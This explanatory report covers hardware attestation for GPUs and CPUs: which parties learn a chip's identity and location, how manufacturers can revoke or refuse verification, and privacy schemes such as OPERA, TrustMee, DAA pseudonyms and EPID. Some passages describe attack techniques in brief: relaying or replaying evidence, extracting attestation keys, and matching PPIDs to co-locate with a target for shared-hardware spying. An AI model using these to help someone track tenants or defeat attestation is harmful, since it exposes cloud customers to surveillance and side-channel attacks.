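GPU B may never have left Germany. Birch could have moved its checking software to Poland, or begun to use a proxy there, a computer that forwards requests under its own address. Something similar happens when a customer uses Intel Trust Authority, because Intel forwards the GPU evidence and NVIDIA presumably sees Intel's address. The evidence itself doesn't establish where the GPU is either. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that evidence from Intel and AMD processors certifies what a machine is running but not where it is. A dishonest operator can also relay evidence from a machine somewhere else.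 A customer that chooses the nonce could even resend old evidence, so that a GPU that had been in a crate for a week would seem to be at work.

The three GPUs may not form a cluster, because network address translation lets many machines share one public address. They could be in one server or in three buildings with a common internet connection. NVIDIA's optional NVSwitch field would be better evidence, since GPUs attached to the same switches are almost certainly in the same installation. The log also omits GPUs that never attest or whose owner checks them offline, so Birch could have 3 GPUs in Poland or 3,000. GPU C may have been there for a year before anyone checked it, and GPU A may have left after 4 April.

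Caching reduces the number of log entries, because a customer who reuses a stored answer or certificate sends no new request. GPU B might appear only once, in Germany, in the log of a key service like AMD's, even if it later moved.

The log is fairly good evidence that the GPU recorded on 2 March and the GPU recorded on 4 April are the same one, provided nobody has stolen its key. Rezabek and colleagues cite physical attacks that have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors with equipment costing under $1,000. A thief with such a key could make one chip appear to be in two countries on the same day.

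A larger log would support firmer conclusions. If 500 GPUs stopped appearing under one account in the same week and then appeared together under another, with addresses in another country, it would be much more likely that they had been sold and shipped than that they had been rented in 500 unrelated deals.

### Cloud operators

A cloud company knows where its chips are without attestation, because it installed them. It also knows which customer used each machine, for how long and from which addresses. Intel's caching software gives the company an inventory of its platforms as well. According to Intel, the software's database has an entry for each platform under a unique 16-byte ID, linked to the platform's certificates.

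The operator can also see some of the customer's software. On an AMD processor, the hypervisor supplies the first pages of a virtual machine unencrypted, and the processor then encrypts and measures them. The operator can read this starting image, so customers should not put secrets in it. Since October 2024, AMD's specification has also let the host request an attestation report about a customer's virtual machine without involving the customer. The report is marked as the host's own request, and the customer's 512 bits are left empty. The operator learns little new from it but does get signed proof. Once the machine is running, memory encryption should prevent the operator from reading the data and the model.

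Eisoldt and colleagues found that on Azure's ordinary AMD confidential machines, Microsoft's software layer requests the report at startup and stores it, and the customer later reads the stored copy. The customer can also get the chip's certificate from Azure. If the customer chooses Microsoft's optional verification service, Microsoft also judges the evidence. AMD then learns very little about individual checks, but Microsoft can record nearly all of them. The report's date is also less informative, because it shows when the machine started, not when the customer checked it.

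### Tenants who share a machine

Each tenant sees only its own evidence, but two tenants can compare theirs to find out whether they used the same platform. Rezabek and colleagues note that Intel's PPID is unique to the CPU and available to every TDX virtual machine on it. Suppose the hospital and a bank rent from the same cloud company. Each hashes the PPID in its evidence and sends the hash to the other. If the hashes match, both used the same platform, and if their sessions overlapped, they used it at the same time. AMD's chip ID allows the same comparison unless the operator hides it. *CoRIM-SEV*, a draft data format for AMD evidence, treats the chip ID as a group identifier because all the virtual machines on a chip share it.

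Sometimes one side can make this comparison alone. Many services that run on protected hardware send their evidence to any user who asks, to prove that the protection is on. A stranger could request that evidence, read the PPID, and rent virtual machines from the same cloud company until one has the same PPID. The stranger would then be sharing a processor with the target, which is the starting point for some attacks that spy through shared hardware. Comparing PPIDs also has legitimate uses, such as checking that a main server and its backup are on different machines.

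A single tenant can also estimate how many machines a cloud company has, using the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Say it rents 100 servers one week and notes their IDs, then rents another 100 the next week and finds 5 it has seen before. The estimate is

*N* ≈ (100 × 100) / 5 = 2,000

This assumes the company assigns servers at random. If it tends to give returning customers the same machines, the estimate will be too low.

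### AMD's option to mask the chip ID

AMD lets the operator replace the chip ID in attestation reports with zeros. The hypervisor controls this setting for the whole system, so a tenant can neither switch it on nor refuse it.

To hide a chip's ID from tenants, the operator has to mask it in the attestation report and have the chip sign with the VLEK, a key that a cloud provider's chips can share. Masking does little if the chip signs with its usual key, the VCEK, because the tenant can read the same ID in the VCEK certificate. Using the VLEK without masking isn't enough because, under AMD's specification, the firmware still includes the chip ID in the report.

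| Signing key | Masking of the chip ID | Chip ID in the report | Chip ID in the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCEK | Off | Yes | Yes |
| VCEK | On | No | Yes |
| VLEK | Off | Yes | No |
| VLEK | On | No | No |

The operator should also disable the VCEK for each virtual machine, or a tenant may be able to choose it instead of the VLEK. A virtual machine can also request a secret key derived from the VCEK from the processor, and the same machine with the same settings should get the same key each time it runs on the same chip. The tenant could use that key to recognise the chip even without an ID in the report, and disabling the VCEK prevents this too.

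A separate setting masks the chip key itself. The firmware then leaves reports unsigned, which protects the chip's identity but makes attestation useless.

With both masking and the VLEK in use, a tenant of a provider with 50,000 otherwise identical chips would still need 15.6 bits of information to identify the right one. The report would still contain the processor's family and firmware versions, which could narrow down the possible chips, and a 256-bit report ID that stays the same for the life of the virtual machine. This ID links reports from one virtual machine to each other, but not to reports from the next virtual machine on that chip.

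AMD can still identify the chip. To install a VLEK, the provider sends AMD the chip's ID and firmware version and receives key material encrypted for that chip. According to AMD, the provider's name in the VLEK certificate comes from the certificate the provider uses to log in, so AMD also knows which provider made the request. The firmware deletes the key material when the reported firmware version changes, and the provider then has to load more. AMD could therefore compile a list of a provider's chips and their firmware updates, even though tenants see no chip IDs.

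Cloud companies differ in which key they use. In 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues found that Azure used the VCEK and AWS used the VLEK. That AWS uses the VLEK does not show that it also masks the chip ID.

### Governments

A government that can compel one of these parties to hand over records can get whatever that party has kept. The manufacturer may have the chip's identity, a network address, a time and perhaps an account. The cloud company knows which building the chip is in and the customer's name, and the tenant knows what the machine was used for. A government could easily combine these records because the same chip identifier can appear in all of them. In the invented log, the cloud company's rental records would show whether GPU A had changed owners, and an internet provider could probably identify who was using Address 3.

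A government using its legal powers can obtain only records that someone kept. If the hospital checks its GPU with stored files, NVIDIA has no record of the check, though the hospital and the cloud company may have one. If its law allows, a government might instead order a company to start keeping logs.

The United States is in an unusual position because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies. An American court could order one of them to hand over records about chips in countries where the cloud company would ignore an American request. NVIDIA's privacy notice for NRAS and the technical documents for Intel's and AMD's certificate services don't describe how the companies would handle such an order. The omission is weak evidence either way, since companies usually handle legal demands under general policies and sometimes aren't allowed to disclose the demands.

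Even with everyone's attestation logs, a government would not have a hospital's patient records or its model. It might learn that the hospital had used forty GPUs for three weeks, and from that it could make a fair guess at the model's size.

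## What power does the verification service give the manufacturer, and can customers do without it?

A manufacturer can make a working chip fail attestation. The chip still computes, but anyone who requires a passing result will refuse to use it. Customers can avoid most day-to-day dependence on the manufacturer by keeping copies of its data and running their own verifiers. They still need its root key to recognise an unfamiliar chip as genuine, and its revocation data to find out about stolen keys.

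### How a manufacturer can make attestation fail

The simplest way for the manufacturer to use this power is to stop answering requests. If NVIDIA blocks the hospital's account with its remote attestation service, NRAS, the hospital's key server gets no result to act on. A hospital with its own verifier can continue until its stored certificate-status responses expire.

NVIDIA's contracts give it broad rights to withhold the service. Its January 2025 terms for free research use exclude production systems and promise no level of service. They also place the attestation services under the company's general cloud agreement, which lets NVIDIA suspend a free service at any time for any reason. NVIDIA can end a paid service on written notice if the customer seriously breaches the terms, if NVIDIA reasonably judges that a law requires it, or if the customer sues NVIDIA over the service.

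An outage has the same effect as a refusal. NVIDIA aims to resolve critical outages within 24 hours for paying customers, but doesn't guarantee it. Reports of an outage specific to attestation at NVIDIA or Intel are hard to find. The status page that covers NVIDIA's attestation services lists an incident on 10 June 2025 that affected NGC, NVIDIA's cloud platform for GPU software, but the entry doesn't mention attestation. NVIDIA resolved it the same day. Customers get their attestation API keys through an NGC account, so a problem with NGC might interfere with attestation even if the verification services are running.

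Revoking a certificate is more selective, because it can affect a single chip. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises a user who sees a revocation error to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The same error appears if NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. A GPU's chain includes a certificate for its model, so revoking that one should make every GPU of that model fail attestation. NVIDIA would be unlikely to do this to paying customers unless someone had stolen the certificate's key. For some products, NVIDIA may be able to revoke a certificate that covers fewer devices. Its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists at least two lower-level certificates for one type of switch tray, so revoking one would presumably affect only some of the trays.

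In November 2025, Intel revoked a genuine key that a bot was using to produce fake evidence. Academic researchers had published the bot along with an attack called TEE.fail. Intel updated its revocation lists and told customers to make sure theirs dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. A checking tool supplied with the bot used an older copy of the list and kept accepting the fakes. Revocation therefore works only on verifiers that fetch the new list. It can also prevent a server from getting new certificates, because Intel registers a server with several processors only if the platform is genuine and Intel has not revoked it.

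The manufacturer can also change which firmware it approves. This is a poor way to target one customer, because the same reference file applies to every NVIDIA GPU with a given driver. But working chips can fail attestation by accident if their measurements don't match the file. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The GPUs then run normally, but the repair changes their measurements, and five driver versions did not recognise the change. Repaired GPUs with those drivers could fail attestation until their operators upgraded. NVIDIA had revoked nothing, and it suggested that operators show its notice to their security teams to explain the failures.

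Intel lets customers choose between "early" and "standard" verification data, but it sets the dates for both. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice posted by Scott_R_Intel on the company's forum, describes a 12-month gap between the two. A customer who chooses the standard data has up to a year longer before the check treats old firmware as out of date.

A manufacturer can also shut down a verification service. NVIDIA's cloud agreement allows this, and requires the company only to try to notify paying customers and offer them something similar. In April 2025, Intel closed the service that its anonymous attestation scheme relied on.

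Licence terms can stop a business even if all its chips pass verification. Commercial users need a paid licence. Under the terms NVIDIA last modified in September 2026, they must keep records of their use during the subscription and for three years afterwards. NVIDIA may audit these records, normally no more than once a year. The older research terms forbid customers from using the results to build a competing product without NVIDIA's written approval, which could hinder a rival verification service.

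A court or government could order the manufacturer to do any of these things. NVIDIA's cloud agreement already bars customers from providing the service to embargoed countries and certain military users, and lets NVIDIA report suspected violations to the authorities. If the United States sanctioned a cloud company, NVIDIA might have to close the company's account and, depending on the order, revoke its GPUs as well. This would have the same effect as revoking them because of a stolen key. The results from NVIDIA include a field for the reason, but NVIDIA decides what goes in it.

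These contracts show what NVIDIA may do, not that it has ever cut off a customer.

### Why a revoked GPU still computes

Suppose the hospital starts a training run on Monday. The GPU passes attestation, the key server sends the key, and the rented server decrypts the patient records. On Tuesday NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate. This changes NVIDIA's records but sends nothing to the GPU, so the run continues. On Friday the server restarts after a power cut and has to request the key again. This time the hospital's verifier receives the answer "revoked", and the key server withholds the key. The GPU still works, but it can't train on the patient records because they are still encrypted.

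The cloud company can rent the same GPU to another customer, and it will run at full speed if that customer doesn't ask for attestation. A company that trains models on its own GPUs in its own building may never attest them, and revocation wouldn't slow its training.

The hospital writes the policy for its key server, so it could also accept the GPU despite NVIDIA's revocation if it thought the revocation was mistaken or politically motivated. It would then run the risk that a thief really did have the key.

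Overruling NVIDIA is much harder for a business whose customers do the checking. For example, a company might sell a private AI assistant to banks that each run their own verifier. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of the company's GPUs, the company would have to persuade every bank to ignore the warning.

How quickly the revocation takes effect depends on how often the banks check. Say the company has 100 servers and restarts each one every ten days, on a staggered schedule. If the banks check a server only when it starts, they will reject about ten more servers each day. If they ask for new evidence every hour and reuse each status answer for up to a day, they will reject all 100 within about 25 hours.

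In a remote shutdown, a mechanism inside the chip would switch it off, either on command or because the chip had not received regular permission to continue. This would work whether or not anyone checked the chip's attestation, so it would stop the company's assistant, the private training run, and the work of the customer who never asked for attestation. Revocation is much weaker, but it could be just as damaging to a business like the company that works with banks.

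### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. CTV News reported that the Trump administration had allowed NVIDIA to resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier.

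Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which notes that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. A bill called the Chip Security Act has that aim. The regulator also cites unnamed American AI experts, who had reportedly said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "already mature". Neither point shows that the H20 has such functions. If anything, the lawmakers' campaign suggests that they thought exported chips lacked them.

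The fear of remote shutdown is justified only if the H20 has circuitry, firmware or driver code that can disable it, and an outsider has a way to trigger it. The trigger could be a message over the internet or a firmware update that the owner installs without knowing what is in it. A demonstration on a real H20 would prove that remote shutdown is possible.

NVIDIA's attestation service already makes limited tracking possible, but only when someone requests a check. To track chips whose owners never use attestation, NVIDIA would need the chip or its software to send data unprompted. An owner could look for that traffic on the network or keep the machines off the internet.

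NVIDIA first replied that its chips have no backdoors through which anyone could access or control them remotely. In August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips have any of these. NVIDIA also argued that chips should never have kill switches or backdoors because hackers and hostile states could use them too. Its main example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

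The denial is true only if no chip that NVIDIA has sold contains a hidden function of this kind. NVIDIA is in a good position to know, but outsiders can't easily confirm it because the company has not published its full design. They could refute the denial by finding one working example, but tests that find nothing can't completely prove it. The denial is still plausible, because a secret switch would be a commercial disaster for NVIDIA if anyone found it.

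The power to revoke certificates is consistent with NVIDIA's denial that its chips have kill switches. NVIDIA uses "kill switch" to mean something hardwired into the chip and beyond the user's control, and contrasts it with optional software that the user controls. Revoking a certificate doesn't disable anything in the chip, and it affects only people who choose to check. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Revocation is more like the dealer cancelling the car's safety certificate. The car would still start, but a taxi firm that required the certificate wouldn't use it.

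Attestation fits less well with the statement's emphasis on the user's knowledge and consent, because a GPU's owner and its user are often different companies. NVIDIA's commercial terms forbid cloud companies from blocking customers' direct use of NVIDIA's confidential-computing tools and services. Customers can therefore check a cloud company's machines without relying solely on that company, but they can also send NVIDIA a GPU's identity even if the owner objects.

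NVIDIA's warning about single points of failure also applies to attestation, though less severely. An intruder who could sign NVIDIA's status answers could make healthy GPUs appear revoked to customers who rely on them.

### Stored data and customer-run verifiers

A customer who stores the manufacturer's data can get through a refusal or an outage for as long as the data remain valid. That period ranges from seven years for an AMD chip certificate to perhaps a day for NVIDIA's status responses. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs on Intel processors, tells its operators to keep a local cache so that they don't depend on live access to Intel, although the first step in its instructions is to register with Intel.

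With NVIDIA, the protection depends on when the customer last refreshed its answers. Suppose each answer lasts 24 hours, the hospital renews it only when it expires, and the expiry times for its GPUs are spread evenly over the day. Twelve hours into an outage at NVIDIA, half of the GPUs would have no valid answer, and after 24 hours none would. If the hospital renewed every answer hourly, all of its GPUs would have valid answers for at least the first 23 hours of an outage. But it would send NVIDIA 24 times as many requests, each identifying a GPU, which would give NVIDIA a more detailed record of the hospital's GPUs.

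The cloud company can also fetch the certificates and status answers and attach them to the server's evidence, which keeps the hospital out of the manufacturer's logs. Attached data expire just as stored data do, so if the manufacturer refuses to deal with the cloud company, the hospital will eventually receive evidence it can't check.

Customers can run the verifier themselves with Intel's DCAP tools or NVIDIA's local verifier, and they then decide whether a processor passes. If the hospital does this, NVIDIA never receives the GPU's evidence and so can't fail the GPU. The hospital can also use its saved reference files to keep accepting a driver that NVIDIA no longer approves, though this may be unwise if NVIDIA withdrew its approval because of a security flaw. The hospital still needs the manufacturer's certificates and status answers, and a business that uses NVIDIA's tools commercially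 still needs the licence.

Under the contract terms, a company that stores NVIDIA's results for use in a product must tell its users promptly about any revocation and publish how often it refreshes its copies. The terms don't allow it to keep a revoked GPU in use by passing on old results without saying so.

An independent verification service could do this work for the hospital, but it would need the same data from NVIDIA. Intel needs that data even when its Trust Authority service checks GPUs with its own verifier.

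### OPERA

In *OPERA*, Chen, Zhang and Lai (2019) tried to take Intel out of individual checks. At the time, Intel's SGX processors signed evidence about an enclave, the protected part of a program, with Intel's anonymous scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Intel's software encrypted the evidence so that only Intel's service could read it, so every check had to go through Intel. The signature hid which machine had produced the evidence, but Intel could still see who was asking for the check, which enclave it concerned, who had signed the enclave's code, and 64 bytes of data the program had attached. Chen and colleagues also thought a single online service would be too slow for systems that attest constantly, such as clouds that start and stop many small programs.

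OPERA uses two kinds of enclave with published code, so anyone can confirm that they don't collect information about customers. It works as follows:

1. An issuing enclave on a public server creates the secret key for a new group of machines. It proves to Intel's service that it is running on a genuine processor, and Intel's signed answer becomes part of the group's certificate.
2. On each machine that customers will use, an attestation enclave proves itself to the issuing enclave, again with Intel's help. It receives its own signing key as a member of the group.
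3. When a customer's enclave needs to prove itself, the attestation enclave on the same machine checks it and signs its evidence.
4. The customer verifies the signature, the group's certificate and the dates without contacting Intel.

The issuing and attestation enclaves have to renew their approval from Intel regularly, for instance once a day. With daily renewal, a machine that attests 10,000 times a day would need one check by Intel instead of 10,000, plus a daily check of the issuing enclave that all the machines in the group share. Intel would see only OPERA's public enclaves, not the customer's program. The customer couldn't tell which machine had signed, because the group members' signatures don't identify them. OPERA also rounds the time of a machine's last approval, to the day if approval is daily, because an exact time might identify the machine.

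Chen and colleagues tested a prototype of OPERA on a laptop and averaged the results of 10,000 runs. Producing the evidence took 5.17 milliseconds and verifying it took 13.81, for a total of about 19. With Intel's service, the two steps took 8.46 and 195.25 milliseconds, or about 204 in total, so OPERA was nearly 11 times as fast. Most of the difference came from the verification step, where Intel's figure included communication over Wi-Fi and the internet. A data centre with a better connection might see a smaller gain. The researchers also used empty revocation lists, and longer lists would probably have slowed OPERA down.

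OPERA stops Intel from seeing individual checks and lets a customer carry on through a short refusal or outage, but Intel can still revoke a machine, which then fails its next renewal. Intel could also refuse to serve the organisations that run OPERA. Chen and colleagues argued that this would be difficult if many organisations took part, because under the existing design Intel could ban the organisations but not particular enclaves. Their argument depended on OPERA becoming popular and Intel not changing its design. The prototype also relied on Intel's EPID service, which Intel has since closed.

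The paper sketches another version that uses DCAP and could in principle work today. Each machine would show its Intel certificate to the issuing enclave, which would check it, keep no record of it and issue an anonymous key. This version would still depend on Intel's certificates and revocation lists. The group's secret key would also be a very attractive target, because anyone who extracted it from the issuing enclave could create as many fake members as they liked. Chen and colleagues assumed that an up-to-date SGX processor would keep such a key safe. Cheap physical attacks on Intel processors have made that assumption harder to defend, at least when an attacker has physical access to the server.

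### TrustMee

With TrustMee, a 2026 system by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, the verifier doesn't need built-in code for each platform, so a customer doesn't have to wait for an update before checking a new chip. The evidence includes either the program that can check it or a reference to that program. The verifier runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't interfere with anything else.

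A dishonest cloud company could attach a program that approves everything. TrustMee therefore records a hash of the program and, if the program is signed, the signer's public key. The hospital specifies in its policy which programs or signers to accept. The server can also attach the manufacturer's certificates and revocation data, so the check needs no network connection.

In the researchers' tests, with 50 runs for each setting, checking AMD evidence was 3.67 times slower in the sandbox than with ordinary code. When the verifier handled the cryptography outside the sandbox, the check was 1.47 times slower, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds. TrustMee checked Intel TDX evidence 3.3% faster than the existing verifier, but only because the researchers had replaced Intel's software library with a faster one. Attaching Intel's certificates and related data increased a TDX request from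 about 7 to 29 kilobytes, which is negligible on most networks.

TrustMee makes it easier for customers to stop using the manufacturer's verification service, and the attached data protect them against a refusal by the manufacturer until the data expire. It does not protect them against revocation, because the checking program still follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root. The prototype covers AMD and Intel processors but not NVIDIA GPUs.

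The checking program could also give the manufacturer a new kind of influence over the hospital. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues expect the company behind a chip, or a trusted outside project, to write and sign this program. If the hospital accepts anything with the manufacturer's signature, the manufacturer can release a new version that rejects older chips. The signatures also expire, so the manufacturer could decline to renew one. The hospital can protect itself by accepting only one exact version, identified by its hash, or a program from an independent developer, but someone then has to watch for security flaws in the chosen program.

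### Doing without the manufacturer's root key

All of these systems still need the manufacturer's root key the first time a customer checks a chip. Chen and colleagues point out that only Intel can put long-term secrets into its processors, so every alternative service must initially rely on Intel to confirm that a key is genuine. The same is true of NVIDIA and AMD.

A customer could rely on the manufacturer to verify each chip once, then use its own records. Suppose the hospital bought 20 NVIDIA GPUs, checked each one on delivery and saved their identity certificates. After that, its verifier could accept those 20 GPUs and ignore NVIDIA's status service. NVIDIA could then refuse to answer status requests, or revoke all 20 certificates, without affecting the hospital's key server.

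The hospital would need another way to find out about stolen keys. If someone extracted the key from one of the 20 GPUs, the hospital's verifier would keep accepting forged evidence until a person removed that GPU from the list. That risk might be acceptable for machines in the hospital's own locked basement. The list would be of little use for rented GPUs, because the cloud company may supply a different one each time, and the hospital would need NVIDIA's certificates again for every new GPU.

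## How can a chip prove it is genuine without saying which chip it is?

A hospital that rents GPUs needs to know that each one is genuine, but it rarely needs to know which one it has. Per-device certificates reveal both. In the early 2000s, cryptographers worked out how a chip could prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. They designed the method for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on computer motherboards, and Intel later built a version into its processors.

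It is difficult to hide each chip among the others while still being able to reject a stolen key. A manufacturer could easily provide anonymity alone by putting the same private key in every chip. But as Camenisch explains in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, once a thief extracts that key from one chip and publishes it, nobody can tell a real chip from a fake.

### The Privacy CA

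The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies TPMs, first used a trusted intermediary called a privacy certification authority, or Privacy CA. Each TPM has a permanent endorsement key that identifies it, and the authority knows the endorsement keys of all genuine TPMs. The procedure is as follows:

1. The TPM creates a new pair of keys, called an attestation identity key.
2. It sends the new public key to the authority and uses its endorsement key to prove where the request came from.
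3. The authority finds the endorsement key on its list and signs a certificate for the new key.
4. The TPM signs its evidence with the new key and shows the relying party the certificate.

The relying party never sees the endorsement key, so if the chip gets a new certificate for each session, the hospital can't link Monday's session to Thursday's. The authority can remove a known stolen key from its list. It can also refuse a key that makes suspiciously many requests, since several machines may be using copies of it.

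However, the authority knows which chip is behind every certificate. Suppose it issues certificates 501 and 502 to the same TPM, which shows the first to a hospital and the second to a bank. The hospital and the bank can't tell from their logs that they dealt with the same chip, but anyone who has both those logs and the authority's records can.

The authority also has to be online for every transaction, yet as secure as one that normally works offline. Relying parties have to trust it not to certify fakes. Camenisch thought the need for so much trust was the more serious problem, because it was unclear who would provide the service. For data-centre chips, the manufacturer would be the obvious candidate, and it would then see every certificate request.

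### Group signatures

A chip that uses group signatures needs no intermediary once it has joined the group. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. *Foundations of Group Signatures* describes the standard setting, in which a group has one manager, one public key and many members, each with its own secret signing key. The hospital could use the same public key to check a signature from any of 100,000 GPUs.

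Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2020), in *CACTI*, a system that uses such signatures to spare people online puzzles, list the operations. In the setup, the manager creates the group public key and a master secret. After that there are four:

- **Join:** a new member gets a private key and a membership certificate from the manager.
- **Sign:** the member uses them to sign a message.
- **Verify:** anyone with the group public key checks that some member signed.
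- **Open:** the manager uses the master secret to find out which member signed.

Nobody except the manager should be able to identify the signer or tell whether two signatures came from the same member. The manager can't sign in a member's name, so it can't frame an innocent chip. Even if members pool their keys, the manager can still trace any signature they produce.

Opening makes it easy to deal with a stolen key, because the manager can open a suspicious signature, identify the chip and revoke it. But the manager can also identify any honest chip from its signatures, even years later. If NVIDIA managed such a group, a court could give it the hospital's old logs and order it to name every GPU in them. A thief who had only those logs would learn much less than from logs containing today's certificates.

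### Direct anonymous attestation

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA) in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group included it in version 1.2 of the TPM specification. DAA is close to a group signature without the opening operation. The chip chooses a secret number *f*, and the issuer signs *f* without seeing it. The chip holds both *f* and this signature, which is called its credential.

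The issuer knows which chip is joining, and the chip becomes anonymous only after it has joined. *Scrappy* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2024) describes how a TPM joins by sending the issuer its endorsement certificate. The issuer verifies the certificate, checks that it hasn't seen it before, and then encrypts the credential so that only that TPM can read it.

To get a signature on a hidden number, the chip sends the issuer a commitment, the mathematical equivalent of a sealed envelope. Brickell and Li (2007), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, give a simplified version of the original scheme. The chip picks a random number *u* and sends

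*U* = *R*ᶠ · *S*ᵘ mod *n*

where *n*, *R* and *S* are part of the issuer's public key. The random *u* conceals *f*. The issuer, who alone knows the prime factors of *n*, uses them to compute a credential (*A*, *e*, *v*) that satisfies

*A*ᵉ · *R*ᶠ · *S*ᵛ = *Z* mod *n*

for another public number *Z*. Here *v* combines the chip's random number with one from the issuer, so the issuer doesn't know all of it.

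If the chip showed *A* to everyone, *A* would identify it as surely as a serial number. The chip therefore keeps the credential secret and gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the chip holds numbers satisfying the equation but reveals nothing else about them. It also publishes a pseudonym,

*K* = H(basename)ᶠ

and proves that the *f* in the pseudonym is the same as the *f* in the credential. The basename is a text such as the hospital's name, and H is a hash function that turns the text into a number, called the base. The same chip always gives the same pseudonym for the same basename.

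### Pseudonyms in a toy example

Suppose the basename "hospital, Monday" hashes to 3 and "hospital, Tuesday" hashes to 4. The chips calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. One chip's secret is 7 and another's is 5.

| Chip's secret | Monday's pseudonym (base 3) | Tuesday's pseudonym (base 4) |
|---|---|---|
| *f* = 7 | 3⁷ = 2,187, remainder 2 | 4⁷ = 16,384, remainder 8 |
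| *f* = 5 | 3⁵ = 243, remainder 13 | 4⁵ = 1,024, remainder 12 |

If the hospital sees the pseudonyms 2, 13 and 2 on Monday, it knows that two chips have attested, one of them twice. On Tuesday it sees 8 and 12, and it shouldn't be able to tell which of these chips used the pseudonym 2 on Monday.

With numbers this small, the hospital can easily find *f*. The powers of 3 modulo 23 take only 11 different values, so it needs at most 11 attempts to find that 3⁷ gives 2, which means *f* is 7. It can then compute the chip's pseudonym for any day.

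For real use, Brickell and Li recommend a group whose size is a 256-bit prime number, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible secrets. The best published general method for finding *f* takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly the square root of the number of possible secrets. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about ten trillion years.

If the verifier can choose the bases, it can pick ones whose relationship it knows and use that to link pseudonyms in a group of any size. In the example, Tuesday's base, 4, is the cube of Monday's base, 3, modulo 23, since 27 leaves a remainder of 4. The hospital can therefore cube Monday's pseudonyms modulo 23 to get Tuesday's, so 2 becomes 8 and 13 becomes 12. This links the two days without revealing *f*.

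Hashing a text prevents this, because nobody knows of any such relation between the resulting bases. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues report in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that TPM 1.2 accepted a ready-made base for the pseudonym, whereas TPM 2.0 accepts the text and hashes it.

### How the zero-knowledge proof works

The chip must also prove that it knows *f*, or an impostor could publish any number as its pseudonym. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) builds this proof from Schnorr's protocol. For example, the chip with *f* = 7 has the pseudonym 2 under base 3. Exponents work modulo 11 here because 3¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1.

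1. The chip picks a random number *r*, say 4, and sends *t* = 3⁴ = 81, remainder 12.
2. The hospital replies with a random challenge *c*, say 3.
3. The chip sends *s* = *r* − *c* · *f* = 4 − 21 = −17, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. The hospital computes 3ˢ · *K*ᶜ = 3⁵ · 2³. This is 13 · 8 = 104, which leaves 12. That equals *t*, so the hospital accepts.

The check works because the terms containing *f* cancel, leaving 3ʳ. An impostor who guesses the challenge in advance can prepare numbers that pass, but has only a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of guessing an 80-bit challenge. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same *t* could calculate *f* from the two answers, so they must effectively know it already.

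The hospital learns nothing about *f* from the exchange, because the random *r* masks it. The hospital could have invented the same record by choosing *c* = 3 and *s* = 5 first and then computing *t* = 12.

For attestation, the chip replaces the hospital's challenge with a hash of *t*, the message and the public values. The chip can't predict the hash before it fixes *t*, so it can't cheat. Because the hash includes the message, the proof becomes a signature on the message. If the message contains the evidence and the hospital's nonce, the hospital knows a genuine chip signed that evidence recently.

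The chip shows that the credential and the pseudonym contain the same *f* by running both proofs together, with the same *r* and the same answer *s* for *f*. Both checks pass only if the two values of *f* match. A thief therefore can't combine a credential from one chip with a made-up secret to get a new pseudonym.

### How basenames control linkability

Camenisch describes two ways to choose the base. The chip can pick it at random for each signature, so that nobody can link any two of its signatures. Or the chip can derive the base from the verifier's name (the "basename"), so that the verifier can recognise a returning chip but can't match its pseudonym with those seen by other verifiers. Adding the date to the basename limits linking to a single day. If every verifier always used the same basename, the pseudonym would amount to a serial number.

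More elaborate basenames can enforce a quota. Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection*, put a time period and a counter in the basename. If the period is a day and the counter runs from 0 to 9, a user can send ten unlinkable messages a day. An eleventh message has to reuse a basename, so its pseudonym matches an earlier one and the verifier can discard it.

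Some linkability helps catch stolen keys. If a thief copies one key into a thousand fake machines and they all contact the hospital on the same day, the hospital sees the same pseudonym a thousand times. With random bases, the machines would look like a thousand different chips.

Camenisch proposed a way to count requests without linking sessions. The chip first shows its pseudonym to a checking service, which counts how often that pseudonym has appeared. If the count is acceptable, the service issues a one-time certificate that it can't recognise later. The chip then presents the certificate to the hospital, along with a signature under a random base. Even if the hospital ran the checking service itself, it couldn't tell which pseudonym belonged to which session.

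The hospital's basename must also differ from the issuer's. When a chip joins, it gives the issuer a pseudonym under a base derived from the issuer's name, so that the issuer can detect repeated requests. If the hospital used the same base, its pseudonyms would match those in the issuer's records, and the hospital and issuer could together identify every chip.

### EPID

Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li, both at Intel, developed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) mainly to improve on DAA's revocation methods. Their 2007 version used the same kind of arithmetic as the original DAA. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* describes their later version, which uses elliptic curves. Its signatures take up 257 bytes instead of 2,800, and its private keys 129 bytes instead of 670, at a higher level of security.

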